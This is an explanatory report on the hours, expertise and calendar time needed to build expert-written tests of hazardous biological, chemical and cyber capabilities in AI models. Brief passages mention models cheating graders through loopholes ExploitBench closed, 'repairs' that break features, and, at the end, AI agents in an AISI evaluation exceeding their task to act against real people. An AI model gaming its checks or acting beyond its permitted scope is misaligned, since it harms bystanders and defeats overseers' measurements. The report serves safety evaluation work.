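# The labor, expertise and calendar time needed to build expert-written tests of hazardous AI capabilities

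## What is being built and how the labor is counted

A hazard evaluation tests whether an AI model has knowledge or skill that could help someone cause serious biological, chemical or cyber harm. Much of the literature calls this a dangerous capability evaluation. AI developers and a few government institutes run these tests on new models before release. Human specialists do most of the work of writing, checking and trying out the tests, so the supply of good tests depends on how many hours they can give and how soon.

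Developers test partly because they have promised to. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, cites the companies' own safety policies, voluntary commitments made to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers also use the results to decide on safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 sets two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce a known weapon, and the higher one if it could substitute for the few world-class experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached only the lower threshold, and it kept strict biological safeguards on the version for general use. The American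 and British governments' AI safety institutes also jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024, according to a list of public biological evaluations from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

A low score on an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks a skill, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it can do real laboratory work, because tests leave out much of what makes that work hard. Ho and Berg (2025) made this argument in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, after reviewing eight developers. They thought Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its protections for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, when its tests could no longer rule out the risk. They also found that most published biology question sets had quickly become saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them.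 One exception in mid-2025 was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions on which expert virologists averaged about 22%. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting a score of 58% for Mythos 5.1. Builders therefore have to keep replacing their tests with harder ones and repeat the labor each time.

### Four formats

An evaluation consists of items, each of which is a question or task with an answer key or scoring rule. Multiple-choice items take specialists' time to write and check, open-ended items add time for grading, agentic tasks add software engineering, and studies with human participants add the participants' hours.

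Multiple-choice questions take the least labor to score, since a program only has to compare the model's choice with the key. ProtocolQA, part of the biology question set LAB-Bench, is a harmless example. Each question gives the model a published laboratory protocol with an error deliberately added and asks it to spot the mistake. Nearly all the labor comes before the first run, when someone has to write wrong options that would tempt a person with partial knowledge of the subject, and someone has to confirm that only one option is right. Ho and Berg counted automatically graded question sets of this general kind as about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

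In an open-ended question, the model answers in its own words and a grader marks the answer against a rubric, a written list of what earns credit. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI converted ProtocolQA to this format for its o3 model to make the test harder and more realistic. The model still had to find the error, but without a list of options. The research organization RAND ran its questions about choosing biological software tools in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended format adds the work of writing the rubric and applying it to every answer. Either a specialist grades the answers, or a second model does and a specialist should check its marking.

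Specialists do not always agree in their ratings. Anthropic had experts question Mythos 5.1 directly and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. When experts disagree this widely, a single grader is probably not enough, and each additional grader adds a full round of marking.

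In an agentic task, the model uses software tools over many steps and is scored on what it produces. One task in *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) asks models to write a script that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA by a standard, widely documented method. The model gets a command line, a programming environment, web search and a simulator of the robot. A program then checks whether the script runs, whether the volumes and reagents are correct and whether the incubation step is right. Developers have to build and debug all of this for one task, and ABC-Bench has only three tasks, each with up to ten variations. The team also had a model write scripts for a physical robot to see whether the skill carried over to a real laboratory, and the robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. Such a check adds laboratory time to the programming.

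The fourth format is the uplift study, an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without an AI model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes one that the forum funded with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit focused on pandemic prevention. Novices attempt a defined, multi-step laboratory procedure, one group with an AI model and the other with only the internet. Ho and Berg thought studies in a physical laboratory might be too expensive to repeat for every model release, and suggested running them perhaps every six months.

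Some exercises with human participants have no unaided group. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five biologists with specialists in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Every team had the model, and Anthropic compared plant-disease specialists with general biologists. The exercise for the next model, Mythos 5.2, was larger. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's November system card that imply two scenarios with 16 participants each, again with 16 hours to finish. If all of them used the full time, the participants worked 512 hours in total, not counting the time needed for grading.

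### The people and the order of work

The work begins with a threat model, an account of who might misuse an AI model, how, and which of the model's abilities would help them. In a sample text, McCaslin and colleagues describe a small group with about $15,000 and no more than undergraduate science training. The Frontier Model Forum divides a biological threat into six steps, from ideation to amplification, and a team can use such a scheme to decide which steps to write test items for. Red-teamers, specialists who probe a model as an adversary would, are useful at this point for finding harmful capabilities or suggesting items. A project manager finds and schedules all these people and stays until the project ends.

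Next, a domain specialist, called the author, drafts the item. For agentic tasks, a software engineer works alongside the author and builds the environment in which the model acts and the program that scores it.

A second specialist, the validator, then checks that each item is correct, clear and relevant. The yield is the share of drafted items that pass this check and reach the final set. It strongly affects the cost. At a yield of one half, a team that wants 100 items must draft and pay for 200.

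The surviving items go through information-hazard review, which checks that neither an item nor its answer would give an attacker useful help. An item can be acceptable for private testing but unfit to publish. For this reason, Liu and colleagues left the prompt for one of their three tasks out of their paper.

Baseliners then attempt the items so that a model's score can be compared with a human one. The human baseline is the scores or completion times of a defined group of people on the same items. Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work and at least two years of programming in Python, and gave them up to five hours per task without AI help. Their average scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.33 out of 1, below those of every model tested. The researchers suspect that the format lowered the biologists'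 scores, since a biologist would normally do two of the three tasks with a dedicated design tool or by hand, without writing code. A different group, or the same group with its usual tools, might have scored higher.

Baselining also produces attempts that can't be used. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) drew on recorded sessions in which software, machine-learning and cybersecurity professionals worked in the same computing environment as the AI, with bonuses for success and speed. About 460 attempts yielded 286 usable baselines after the researchers removed failures, attempts with problems such as forbidden AI help, and attempts at tasks outside the study.

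The last step is the pilot, a trial run on models before anyone uses the evaluation for decisions. It exposes broken items, such as those whose scoring program rejects a correct answer, and uninformative ones that every model passes or every model fails. Broken items go back to their authors and then through checking again, so in practice some steps repeat.

### Person-months and calendar time

This report measures effort in person-months and calendar time, which can differ widely for the same project. A person-month is 160 hours of one person's work, or four 40-hour weeks. Calendar time is the number of weeks or months from the decision to build an evaluation to its first use.

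Suppose writing a set of items takes 480 hours, or three person-months. Three people working full time would finish in a month. Three specialists who have other jobs and can each spare five hours a week would need 32 weeks, eight times as long for the same labor. Anthropic's November exercise took 512 participant-hours, or 3.2 person-months, but with everyone working at once, the sessions could fit into two eight-hour days.

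Calendar time also depends on which stages have to wait for others. A validator cannot check an item until it is written, but an engineer can build the scoring program while the authors are still drafting, so that work adds person-months but may not lengthen the project. The chain of stages that must follow one another, called the critical path, sets the shortest possible calendar time.

### Gaps in the published record

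Few projects publish their hours, and reporting norms do little to encourage it. The summary checklist for McCaslin and colleagues' standard covers the number of items, the quality control of the grading criteria and the recruitment of baseliners, but not the hours or money spent on building the evaluation. The only duration on it is the time allowed for interpreting results before release. Leaving out labor is reasonable in a standard meant to help readers judge a result. Even the details on the checklist are often missing from reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that many of the details were reported inconsistently and a few appeared in no report.

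Reports on tests outside hazard evaluation also often omit details of the human work involved. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests of how well models interpret images. Forty-nine give a human baseline, and only one of those states a time limit for the people who produced it.

Developers publish little about their hazard evaluations, partly for security reasons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting warns that publishing details of biological tests can draw attention to ways of misusing AI. Ho and Berg accept this concern but doubt that it fully explains the omissions, since developers also leave out harmless facts such as the range of possible scores. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the eight developers they reviewed had released nothing on whether they ran biological evaluations. The total number of hours worked also seems harmless to publish,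 since an attacker would learn almost nothing from it.

Published costs tend to cover only the people a project paid by the task. Liu and colleagues paid baseliners $200 for each finished task, or $6,800 for the 34 attempts they scored. That sum excludes the time that the paper's six authors, five of them at the nonprofit SecureBio, spent designing the tasks and analyzing the results. It also excludes the robot and laboratory space the team used at Tufts Launchpad. Such figures also omit volunteers' time.

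Publication dates can also mislead. The ABC-Bench paper appeared in June 2026, but it cites a system card from May 2025 among those that had already used its tasks. Measuring calendar time up to the paper's publication would overstate it by at least 13 months. Published payments and hours are therefore best read as minimums for the labor, and a publication date as the latest point at which an evaluation could have been ready.

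## Writing biological and chemical questions

Before drafting questions, a team has to break a broad threat into the steps an attacker would need to complete, decide which of those steps it can safely ask about, and find authors who know them well. At least four projects have published figures for parts of this work. The figures vary widely, mainly because the projects asked different things of their authors.

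### Dividing the threat

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. To plan it, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*) wrote a threat model for each field as a sequence of stages. The biological one starts with an idea for an attack, goes through repeated rounds of designing, building and testing an agent, and ends with its release. The chemical one has five stages, from obtaining materials to using the finished weapon, and the cyber one has four. Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions that an attacker might face at these stages.

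The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark of December 2025 has a much more detailed plan. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) began with a rough outline based on earlier research and asked ten biosecurity experts to criticize it. The experts' current and former employers included the FBI, the White House science office and several universities. The final version has nine categories of activity and 27 smaller elements, and the same experts then listed 117 tasks within them. For each task, they noted whether an attacker would have to complete it or would only benefit from it, and how much an AI model might help.

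The experts had to leave out tasks common to all kinds of terrorism, which belong in a more general test. They also had to pick tasks that would stay relevant for at least five years. Durable tasks could save labor later, because when a technique changes or models saturate the questions on one task, a team can rewrite those questions and keep the rest of the plan.

Ackerman and colleagues argue that a large but unorganized set of questions can hide a serious risk. Suppose a model fails three quarters of the questions, but its correct answers to the rest together explain how to complete one important task. Its average score would be low, yet it could give an attacker real help. Liu and colleagues likewise recommend tasks that match individual steps on a path to harm. The argument is convincing, but this planning takes senior people's time. Even two days from each of ten experts would come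 to 160 hours, or one person-month, before anyone had written a question.

### Choosing what to ask

A public test that covered every step accurately would nearly be a manual. Li and colleagues therefore asked about earlier research that leads toward the dangerous material, neighboring topics, and single components that do not amount to a weapon. Their questions on the release of biological agents covered only historical cases.

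WMDP also favored knowledge that is mainly useful for attack, because its second purpose is to test methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge. A model that forgot biosafety rules at the same time would be less useful to legitimate researchers.

These limits make the questions harder to write, because the writers have to know the dangerous material well enough to find a safer question related to it. There is some evidence that WMDP's writers managed this, since two models scored about as well on the public biology questions as on 122 others that the team had held back as too sensitive.

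The bacterial project dealt with the problem differently. Its final items are prompts without answers, which makes it less risky to name real high-threat bacteria, according to Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*. The team wanted to name them because a model's skill with a harmless stand-in may not carry over. Public sources tend to have less laboratory detail on a tightly controlled bacterium and more on its history as a weapon. The team still restricted the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users because it could serve as a blueprint.

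### Finding authors

To build the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio needed authors with laboratory experience. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the team required at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and its recruits averaged almost six. SecureBio found many of them through cold emails, although the project was hard to explain in a short message. Staff also talked to dozens of virologists at the American Society of Virology's annual meeting, and many of those conversations led to further interest.

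Sixty-eight experts submitted questions. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) gives the number of virologists as 57. The lower figure may cover a narrower group, such as those whose questions made the final set.

Virology covers many specialties. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions that SecureBio had matched to the areas they said they knew best. A few excellent virologists working for longer would therefore probably not have produced the same set of questions. The team had to find dozens of people and explain the project to each, and it received an average of seven or eight questions per person.

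Non-specialists could do part of the writing for the bacterial project. Seven specialists and eight people with little or no biological training, typically graduate students, wrote questions that an attacker might ask while working on each of the 117 tasks. Ackerman and colleagues included the non-specialists because an attacker without training would ask different questions from a microbiologist. Each task had at least three writers, including at least one specialist. Tasks where the experts thought AI could help a great deal had five writers, including at least two specialists.

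The 15 writers produced 2,991 questions, or about 200 each. Assuming five minutes per question, the list would have taken about 250 hours, or 1.6 person-months. Non-specialists can contribute to a list like this because they don't have to know the correct answers, as they would if they also had to write an answer key.

### What WMDP's budget could buy

WMDP questions needed answers, but these often came from published sources. Li and colleagues put the cost of the set at over $200,000 for 4,157 questions, or about $48 each. That count comes from an early version. A later release has 3,668 questions, which raises the cost to about $55 each. The breakdown in *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget hazardous knowledge, implies that the later release has 247 fewer biology questions, 238 fewer on cybersecurity and four fewer on chemistry. The reason for the cuts is unclear. For someone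 planning a new set, $48 is closer to the cost per question written, and $55 is closer to the cost per question kept.

At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, $200,000 buys 2,000 hours, or 12.5 person-months. That is 29 minutes per question in the original set, or 33 in the later release. This time includes checking, because at least two experts from different organizations checked every question. If each check took five minutes, the author would have had about 19 minutes to write the question, the correct answer and three plausible wrong ones.

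Someone with the relevant paper already open could write a question in nineteen minutes, and many of the biology questions came from open-access papers. The average may still be misleading for biology, because more than half of the set is about cybersecurity. The cybersecurity questions include 1,090 on reading code or network traffic, and an author can probably write several of these about one program. If the cybersecurity questions were cheaper than average, the biology and chemistry questions cost more than $48 each on average.

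Li and colleagues do not say whose time the $200,000 covers, so it may not include the salaries of the paper's more than 50 authors at universities, companies and nonprofits. If it covers only payments to outside consultants, the project took more labor than the budget implies, perhaps much more. Some of the money could have gone to management or to the lawyers who advised on export rules, which would leave fewer than 2,000 paid hours for the questions. The cost per question is best treated as a lower bound on the full cost per question, and the half hour as a rough guide to what the stated budget could pay for.

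WMDP was easy for models from the start. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 answered about 82% of the biology questions correctly, while AI Frontiers puts the human expert baseline on WMDP at 60%. Ho and Berg thought many of the questions resembled a science quiz. Li and colleagues warn that models had probably seen many of the source papers in training, so a correct answer might show only that a model had memorized a fact. WMDP is now mainly useful as a record of what it cost to write questions of this kind.

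Newer projects seem to have had more money. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for biosecurity proposals, offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects lasting up to a year. At $100 an hour, that would pay for 22 to 38 person-months if nothing were spent on overheads or computing. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the same fund supported both the virology test and the bacterial benchmark. Their grants probably did not come from this call, because its deadline was in January 2025 and both were complete by June 2025. The range indicates what the fund expected a project of this type to cost, and either set may have cost more or less.

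### Turning laboratory experience into questions

To write a textbook question, the author takes a fact from a source, phrases it as a question and invents wrong options. A checker can then confirm the answer in the same source. Practical know-how often has no such source. SecureBio points out that researchers pick up much of it in lab meetings and hallway conversations.

Question writers for the virology test had to start from problems in their own experiments. They had to describe a situation in enough detail for another specialist to work out what had gone wrong or what to do next, without giving the answer away. They often had to find a suitable photograph or microscope image as well. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. Finally, non-experts tried to answer the questions using web searches, and the team removed any that the non-experts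 got right.

Agreeing on the answer is slow too. Several explanations may fit the same failed experiment, and the question's author may know only what worked on one occasion. SecureBio describes its answers as the consensus of a few virologists. The low scores of individual virologists suggest that one person's opinion would have made a poor answer key. Even the consensus may sometimes be wrong, since models consistently disagreed with it in a few cases.

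If a troubleshooting question takes its author four hours (an assumed figure), the 2,000 hours that WMDP's budget might have bought would produce 500 drafts, with no time left for checking. At 20 minutes each, the same hours would produce 6,000 textbook questions.

Ho and Berg considered the virology test much more informative about real risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench. The planted errors in LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA questions save question writers some labor, because the original protocol already contains the right answer. But Ho and Berg doubted that planted errors resemble the mistakes people make, and noted that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

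Some skills cannot be tested with written questions because people learn them only through hands-on work. Ho and Berg thought that skeptics somewhat overstate how much this limits an attacker. Testing it would still require a study in a physical laboratory, and spending more time writing questions would not help.

Tasks with attached data need different preparation. For *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), 14 experts wrote 107 tasks that test whether models recognize biological risks and refuse dangerous requests. Spotting the risk often takes technical ability, as does writing the task, though this is not quite the same as testing whether a model has dangerous skills. In 46 of the tasks, an invented request looks ordinary until the model examines an attached file, such as a DNA sequence or a protein structure. The task writer must invent a believable research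 project, choose or prepare a file that contains the hazard, and keep obvious clues out of the wording. The other 61 tasks are legitimate analyses adapted from published research, and each must cite a real study.

The 107 tasks average 7.6 per expert, about the same as the number of drafts per virologist in SecureBio's project. Wintermute and colleagues report neither hours nor costs, so the similarity may reflect only how much time busy specialists are willing to give. It still suggests that teams should not count on hundreds of demanding items from each author.

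Careful writing can also go to waste when a team runs the test. In BioSecBench-Refusal, AI companies' automatic filters blocked many of the requests before the model could reason about them, so only a fraction of the runs tested whether the model could find the hazard an expert had hidden.

### Discarding drafts

The bacterial project's first round of cuts removed more than half of its writers' 2,991 questions. Researchers dropped those that were incomprehensible or easy to answer without AI, and merged those that meant the same thing. They set aside questions about terrorism in general for possible use in other tests, and moved some very specific requests to the next stage instead of discarding them.

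The team then collected over 7,000 candidate prompts for the final set from web-based prompt generation, red teaming, and existing sets of test questions (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*). It removed duplicates, then assessed whether each remaining prompt could reveal uplift, meaning help beyond what an attacker could get from ordinary sources such as a search engine. After general quality control, 1,010 prompts remained.

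| Stage | Drafts or candidates | Kept | Yield | Drafts needed per item kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial benchmark, attackers' questions | 2,991 | 1,361 | 46% | 2.2 |
| Bacterial benchmark, final prompts | over 7,000 | 1,010 | about 14% | about 7 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | over 500 | 322 | at most 64% | at least 1.6 |

At a yield of 14%, a team would need to write about 690 drafts to end up with 100 items. If each draft took four hours, this would take about 2,770 hours, or 17 person-months. At the virology test's yield of 64%, the team would need about 155 drafts and 620 hours, or 3.9 person-months, which is less than a quarter of the labor.

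The bacterial project's yield was lower because of how it gathered its candidates. Copying prompts from existing tests takes little effort, so it makes sense to collect far too many and filter them afterwards. Many will overlap with each other and with the questions the project's own writers have produced. Specialists who spend an afternoon on one question are unlikely to write the same question several times, and a coordinator can turn down a weak idea before they start. Reviewers also have good reason to repair a draft that took hours to write instead of discarding it, and SecureBio's reviewers did edit questions as well as judge them. The virology test is therefore a better guide to the yield of demanding questions, although it is only one project, and its yield would be a little lower if the number submitted was well over 500.

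The bacterial prompts take little work to draft, partly because nobody has to write an answer key. But experts have to grade the responses each time the team tests a model. Over several models, the grading could easily take longer than the writing.

Sets can also change after first release. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of the virology test with 279 questions, 43 fewer than SecureBio first announced. The number with images fell from 221 to 172, but the number without images rose from 101 to 107, so someone must have added or converted questions as well as deleting others. A budget that ends on the release date would leave out this work.

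### Chemistry

Much less is documented about the chemistry questions. WMDP has 412 of them in its early version and 408 in the later one, about a tenth of the set each time. A proportional share of the $200,000 would be $20,000 to $22,000, or 200 to 220 hours at $100 an hour. But Li and colleagues do not divide the cost by subject, and there is no particular reason to think that chemistry cost the same per question as cybersecurity. Two additional experts checked each chemistry question for sensitive information, a step that was not applied to the cybersecurity questions.

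The chemistry questions are also spread unevenly across the eight categories Li and colleagues used. Of the original 412 questions, 130 test general knowledge, while only 20 deal with purification and 21 with analyzing the product. With 20 questions, a single answer moves the score by five percentage points, so a score for purification alone would be unreliable. Bringing the seven smallest categories up to 100 questions each would take another 418, doubling the set. At WMDP's average cost, that would be $20,000 to $23,000, but the new questions would probably be just as easy for current models as the old ones.

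Harder questions would need chemists to draw on practical experience, but Li and colleagues expect an attacker to work mostly outside regulated laboratories, where many procedures are much more difficult. Professional chemists have little reason to work under such conditions, so an author may have to reason about problems that neither the author nor the validator has encountered. Biosecurity experts are in a similar position when they write about planning an attack. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody who builds these tests has ever planned a biological attack, and that authors have to rely on past cases and deduction.

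Money for writing chemistry questions may also be harder to find. The AI Safety Fund's call covered biosecurity and cybersecurity projects and did not name chemistry. WMDP's total is not broken down by subject, so it is a weak basis for an estimate, though other chemistry projects may have published their hours or costs. The virology test, in which dozens of authors each contributed a handful of questions, is probably the better model for difficult chemistry questions.

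## Building offensive-cyber tasks

WMDP's cybersecurity questions needed the same kind of writing as its biology questions, but testing whether a model can break into a computer system requires working software for each item. The builder has to set up a vulnerable system for the model to attack, prove that someone can exploit it, write a program that scores each attempt, and isolate everything from real computers.

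Builders usually prove that a task can be solved by writing a reference exploit, a working attack of their own. Without one, a team can't easily tell whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because the task was impossible. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) notes that even some tasks based on hacking competitions have turned out to be broken or unsolvable. It also notes that test infrastructure has sometimes introduced its own vulnerabilities, which could give a model an easier way in than the builder intended.

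### The hours behind CVE-Bench

*CVE-Bench*, published in March 2025, tests whether AI agents can attack 40 web applications with known flaws. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues started with vulnerabilities rated "critical" that were published in a US government database between May 1 and June 14, 2024. They kept only those that they could reproduce and that affected free, open-source web applications not tied to a particular operating system.

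The team hosted each application in containers, which are packages of software that run separately from the rest of a computer. Typically one container held the website and another held its database. Some attacks work only if a victim uses the site, so the team simulated the victim. The team then reproduced each exploit. Some vulnerabilities came with a published demonstration they could adapt. For the others, they had to work out the attack from a written description and any fix the software's developers had released. This difference may explain much of the variation in the time needed.

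Setting up the application and reproducing the exploit typically took 5 to 24 person-hours per vulnerability, or 200 to 960 hours (1.25 to 6 person-months) for all 40. The true total is probably well inside this range, since the tasks are unlikely to have all taken the minimum time or all the maximum. At the midpoint of 14.5 hours per task, the total would be 580 hours, or 3.6 person-months. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for WMDP, one task would cost $500 to $2,400, compared with about $48 for a WMDP question.

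These hours seem to leave out the work of designing the scoring system. Zhu and colleagues defined eight outcomes that count as a successful attack, such as making the website unresponsive or logging in as its administrator, and wrote a grader for each application to check for them. The estimate also omits the time spent selecting vulnerabilities, trying to reproduce the ones they dropped, running the AI agents and correcting tasks after release.

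Scoring by outcome means nobody has to judge how well a model attacked, but it has drawbacks. In one case, an agent missed the vulnerability that the team had reproduced and got in through an easier one elsewhere in the same application. The agent deserved the credit, but the task was easier than the team intended. A model also gets no credit if it succeeds in a way that none of the eight outcomes covers.

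The tasks took at most about nine months to build, which is the time between the end of the selection window and publication. The labor alone would not have needed that long, since even 960 hours split evenly among the paper's 16 authors would be only 60 hours each. Different people can reproduce different vulnerabilities at the same time once they have all agreed on how the containers and graders will work.

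### Adding a bug to BountyBench

Many organizations pay bug bounties to outsiders who find and report flaws in their software. BountyBench, published in May 2025, uses 40 bounties from 25 open-source systems, with awards from $10 to $30,485. Each bounty provides three tasks, for a total of 120. In each task, a model has to find a flaw, exploit a flaw that it has been told about, or repair one.

Zhang and colleagues first install a system, start its servers and fill its databases. Next, they follow the bug report to reproduce the flaw and write a script that exploits it without human help. The script has to work in the same environment the AI agent will use, so they test it there automatically. They then check that the developers' patch stops the exploit, or write a patch themselves if there isn't one.

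The team next writes invariants, which are checks that the system still works properly. Without them, a model could "repair" a flaw by breaking the feature that contains it. Some invariants pass on one run and fail on the next even though nothing has changed, so the team runs each one several times and fixes or removes the unreliable ones. The authors review each other's code at every step and read the agents' attempts.

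Lunary, a platform for AI developers and one of the 25 systems, had a flaw that let one user delete another user's project. For this one bug, the team wrote a patch, an exploit, scripts to start the application and its database, and a program to check whether the project had disappeared. It also wrote checks on the database and server, and tests to confirm that users could still register and log in.

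The scoring also uses the patch. When a model has to find a flaw without being told where to look, the scoring program runs the model's attack on the original system and on patched versions. An attack that works on the original but fails after a particular patch has probably used the flaw that the patch repairs. The team can therefore identify the flaw, but only if someone has already added it to the benchmark.

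Vague bug reports slow down the second step, reproducing the flaw. Zhang and colleagues describe the reports as often unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. Even the organization that receives a report may have to exchange messages with the person who wrote it for weeks or months to confirm the problem. A benchmark builder who has only the published report must find the missing steps by trial and error. Instructions that a person could follow in a web browser can also be hard to turn into a script, and a script that works on the builder's computer may fail in the agent's environment.

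Zhang and colleagues say that adding systems and tasks takes "up to tens of hours each", which is too vague to give a firm total. Assuming an average of 10 hours for each of the 25 systems and 40 bounties, the work would take 650 hours, or 4.1 person-months. Assuming 20 hours each, it would take 1,300 hours, or 8.1 person-months. The paper has 33 authors, and another 13 people helped with reviewing, so the work was spread across many people.

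This is probably somewhat more labor than CVE-Bench needed for the same number of vulnerabilities, but it also included writing patches and invariants. The team saved some time by using several bugs from the same system, so 15 of the 40 bounties did not need a new system.

### Building one scorer for many bugs

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) took this kind of saving much further. All 41 of their bugs are in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. This let them write one script that takes a bug's identifier, looks up the vulnerable and repaired versions of V8, and generates the instructions for building the environment.

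Their account of the implementation gives the size of the software but not the hours it took to write. A program of about 2,600 lines runs inside each environment and handles the model's tools and the grading. About 1,000 more lines extend V8, and a separate program of about 1,300 lines manages the test runs. The total is roughly 4,900 lines, or 120 per bug, not counting the script that builds the environments.

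Line counts are a poor guide to the labor that went into ExploitBench. It recognizes 16 levels of progress, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control, and a program has to verify each one without relying on anything the model reports. Lee and Brumley had to close loopholes in early prototypes that could have let a model cheat. They also wrote an audit that looks for signs of cheating and other problems after each run. Two people with less knowledge of browser security might have needed far longer or missed the loopholes.

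Each environment contains nine builds of V8 and takes up about 80 gigabytes, so all 41 need around 3.3 terabytes. Lee and Brumley pinned every outside component they could identify to a particular version, because a later update might change how a bug behaves. Pinning versions takes more care at the start but should reduce repairs later.

The disadvantage is that the scorer works only for V8, and another browser engine would need its own version of some checks. But new V8 bugs should take fairly little work to add. Adding them could be valuable, because noze's article *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

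### Reusing competition challenges

Capture-the-flag competitions are probably the source of tasks that takes the least work to use. Players in these competitions break into a small, deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. The organizers have already built the system and know that it has a solution. The scorer only has to compare the model's answer with the flag, and the players' results already provide a human baseline. The builder still has to package each challenge, connect it to the AI agent and check that it works.

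Cybench is a widely used set of such challenges. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran a version with 39 challenges from four competitions. GPT-5.5 solved 94% of them, so Cybench is close to saturation. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* warns that competition challenges in general may also be close to saturation.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, used public challenges and paid for new ones before it turned to larger simulations. Ghanem (2025) explained why in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. Players post solutions to public challenges online, so a model may have seen them in training. A new challenge avoids this problem, but the institute must find people to attempt it if it wants a human baseline.

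Most of the challenges are also unrealistic. They usually run on Linux, while company networks include Windows and other systems. They tend to have only a few machines, all directly connected, with few false leads and no security staff watching for an intruder. Real attacks involve a lot of slow exploration, which Ghanem thought competitors would find boring. He considered it important to test because models and people may differ most there.

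### Building a whole network

A cyber range is a simulated network for practicing or testing attacks. To build one, a team needs many machines with different operating systems, firewalls between parts of the network, and monitoring tools that behave as they would in a real company. The scorer may need to check whether the model had some effect on the network, not just whether it found a flag.

AISI ran its ranges as virtual machines on its own servers. Ghanem said that containers, which are enough for most competition challenges, would have made it hard to include Windows or realistic monitoring. The contents of the machines also have to be consistent with each other. For example, if a document on one machine describes another part of the network, an attacker should be able to use that information. Ghanem thought it was very hard to create this consistency by combining parts automatically.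 Ranges designed for training people already existed, but he found that they often tested one narrow skill and gave the user little freedom to explore.

SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI thanking the security company for its expertise in designing and building the ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks. AISI describes The Last Ones, one of its early ranges, as a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. AISI can report how many steps a model completes, so a single range provides more information than a pass-or-fail task.

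The most useful published build time is for a later range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. The staff count is missing, but two people working full time for five months would put in about 10 person-months, and five would put in about 25. Either total would be more than the highest estimate for all 40 applications in CVE-Bench.

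The time went into imitating a real company more closely. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency, advised on the design, and experts reviewed the network's security. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, the range had no deliberately planted route for an attacker. This made it more realistic, but it left the builders without an intended route to prove that the range was solvable. If every model had failed, AISI would have struggled to tell whether the models were too weak or the network was impossible to break into. Two models solved it in every completed run, and a third failed every time.

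Expert review missed a configuration error, which Thesis9 reports gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. The models still had no passwords, but their position was much like that of an attacker already inside the network. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately.

AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but a model solved it the first time the institute used it. A harder successor would probably need features that Zero Energy lacked, such as cloud systems, simulated users and a security team that responds to the attack. RAND also recommends that cyber evaluations include active defenders. Each feature would add labor, and any human defenders would have to be present for every run.

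A range can take less time if the builders start from an existing design. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, says a team using its standard designs built a simulated power grid for a US training exercise in under three months. This is weak evidence about how long an AI evaluation would take to build, because AWS is describing its own product and the range was for training people.

### Keeping the model contained

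Isolation is part of the initial build, but it can require more work long afterwards. During one of AISI's cyber evaluations, AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what happened after it reported the incident in August.

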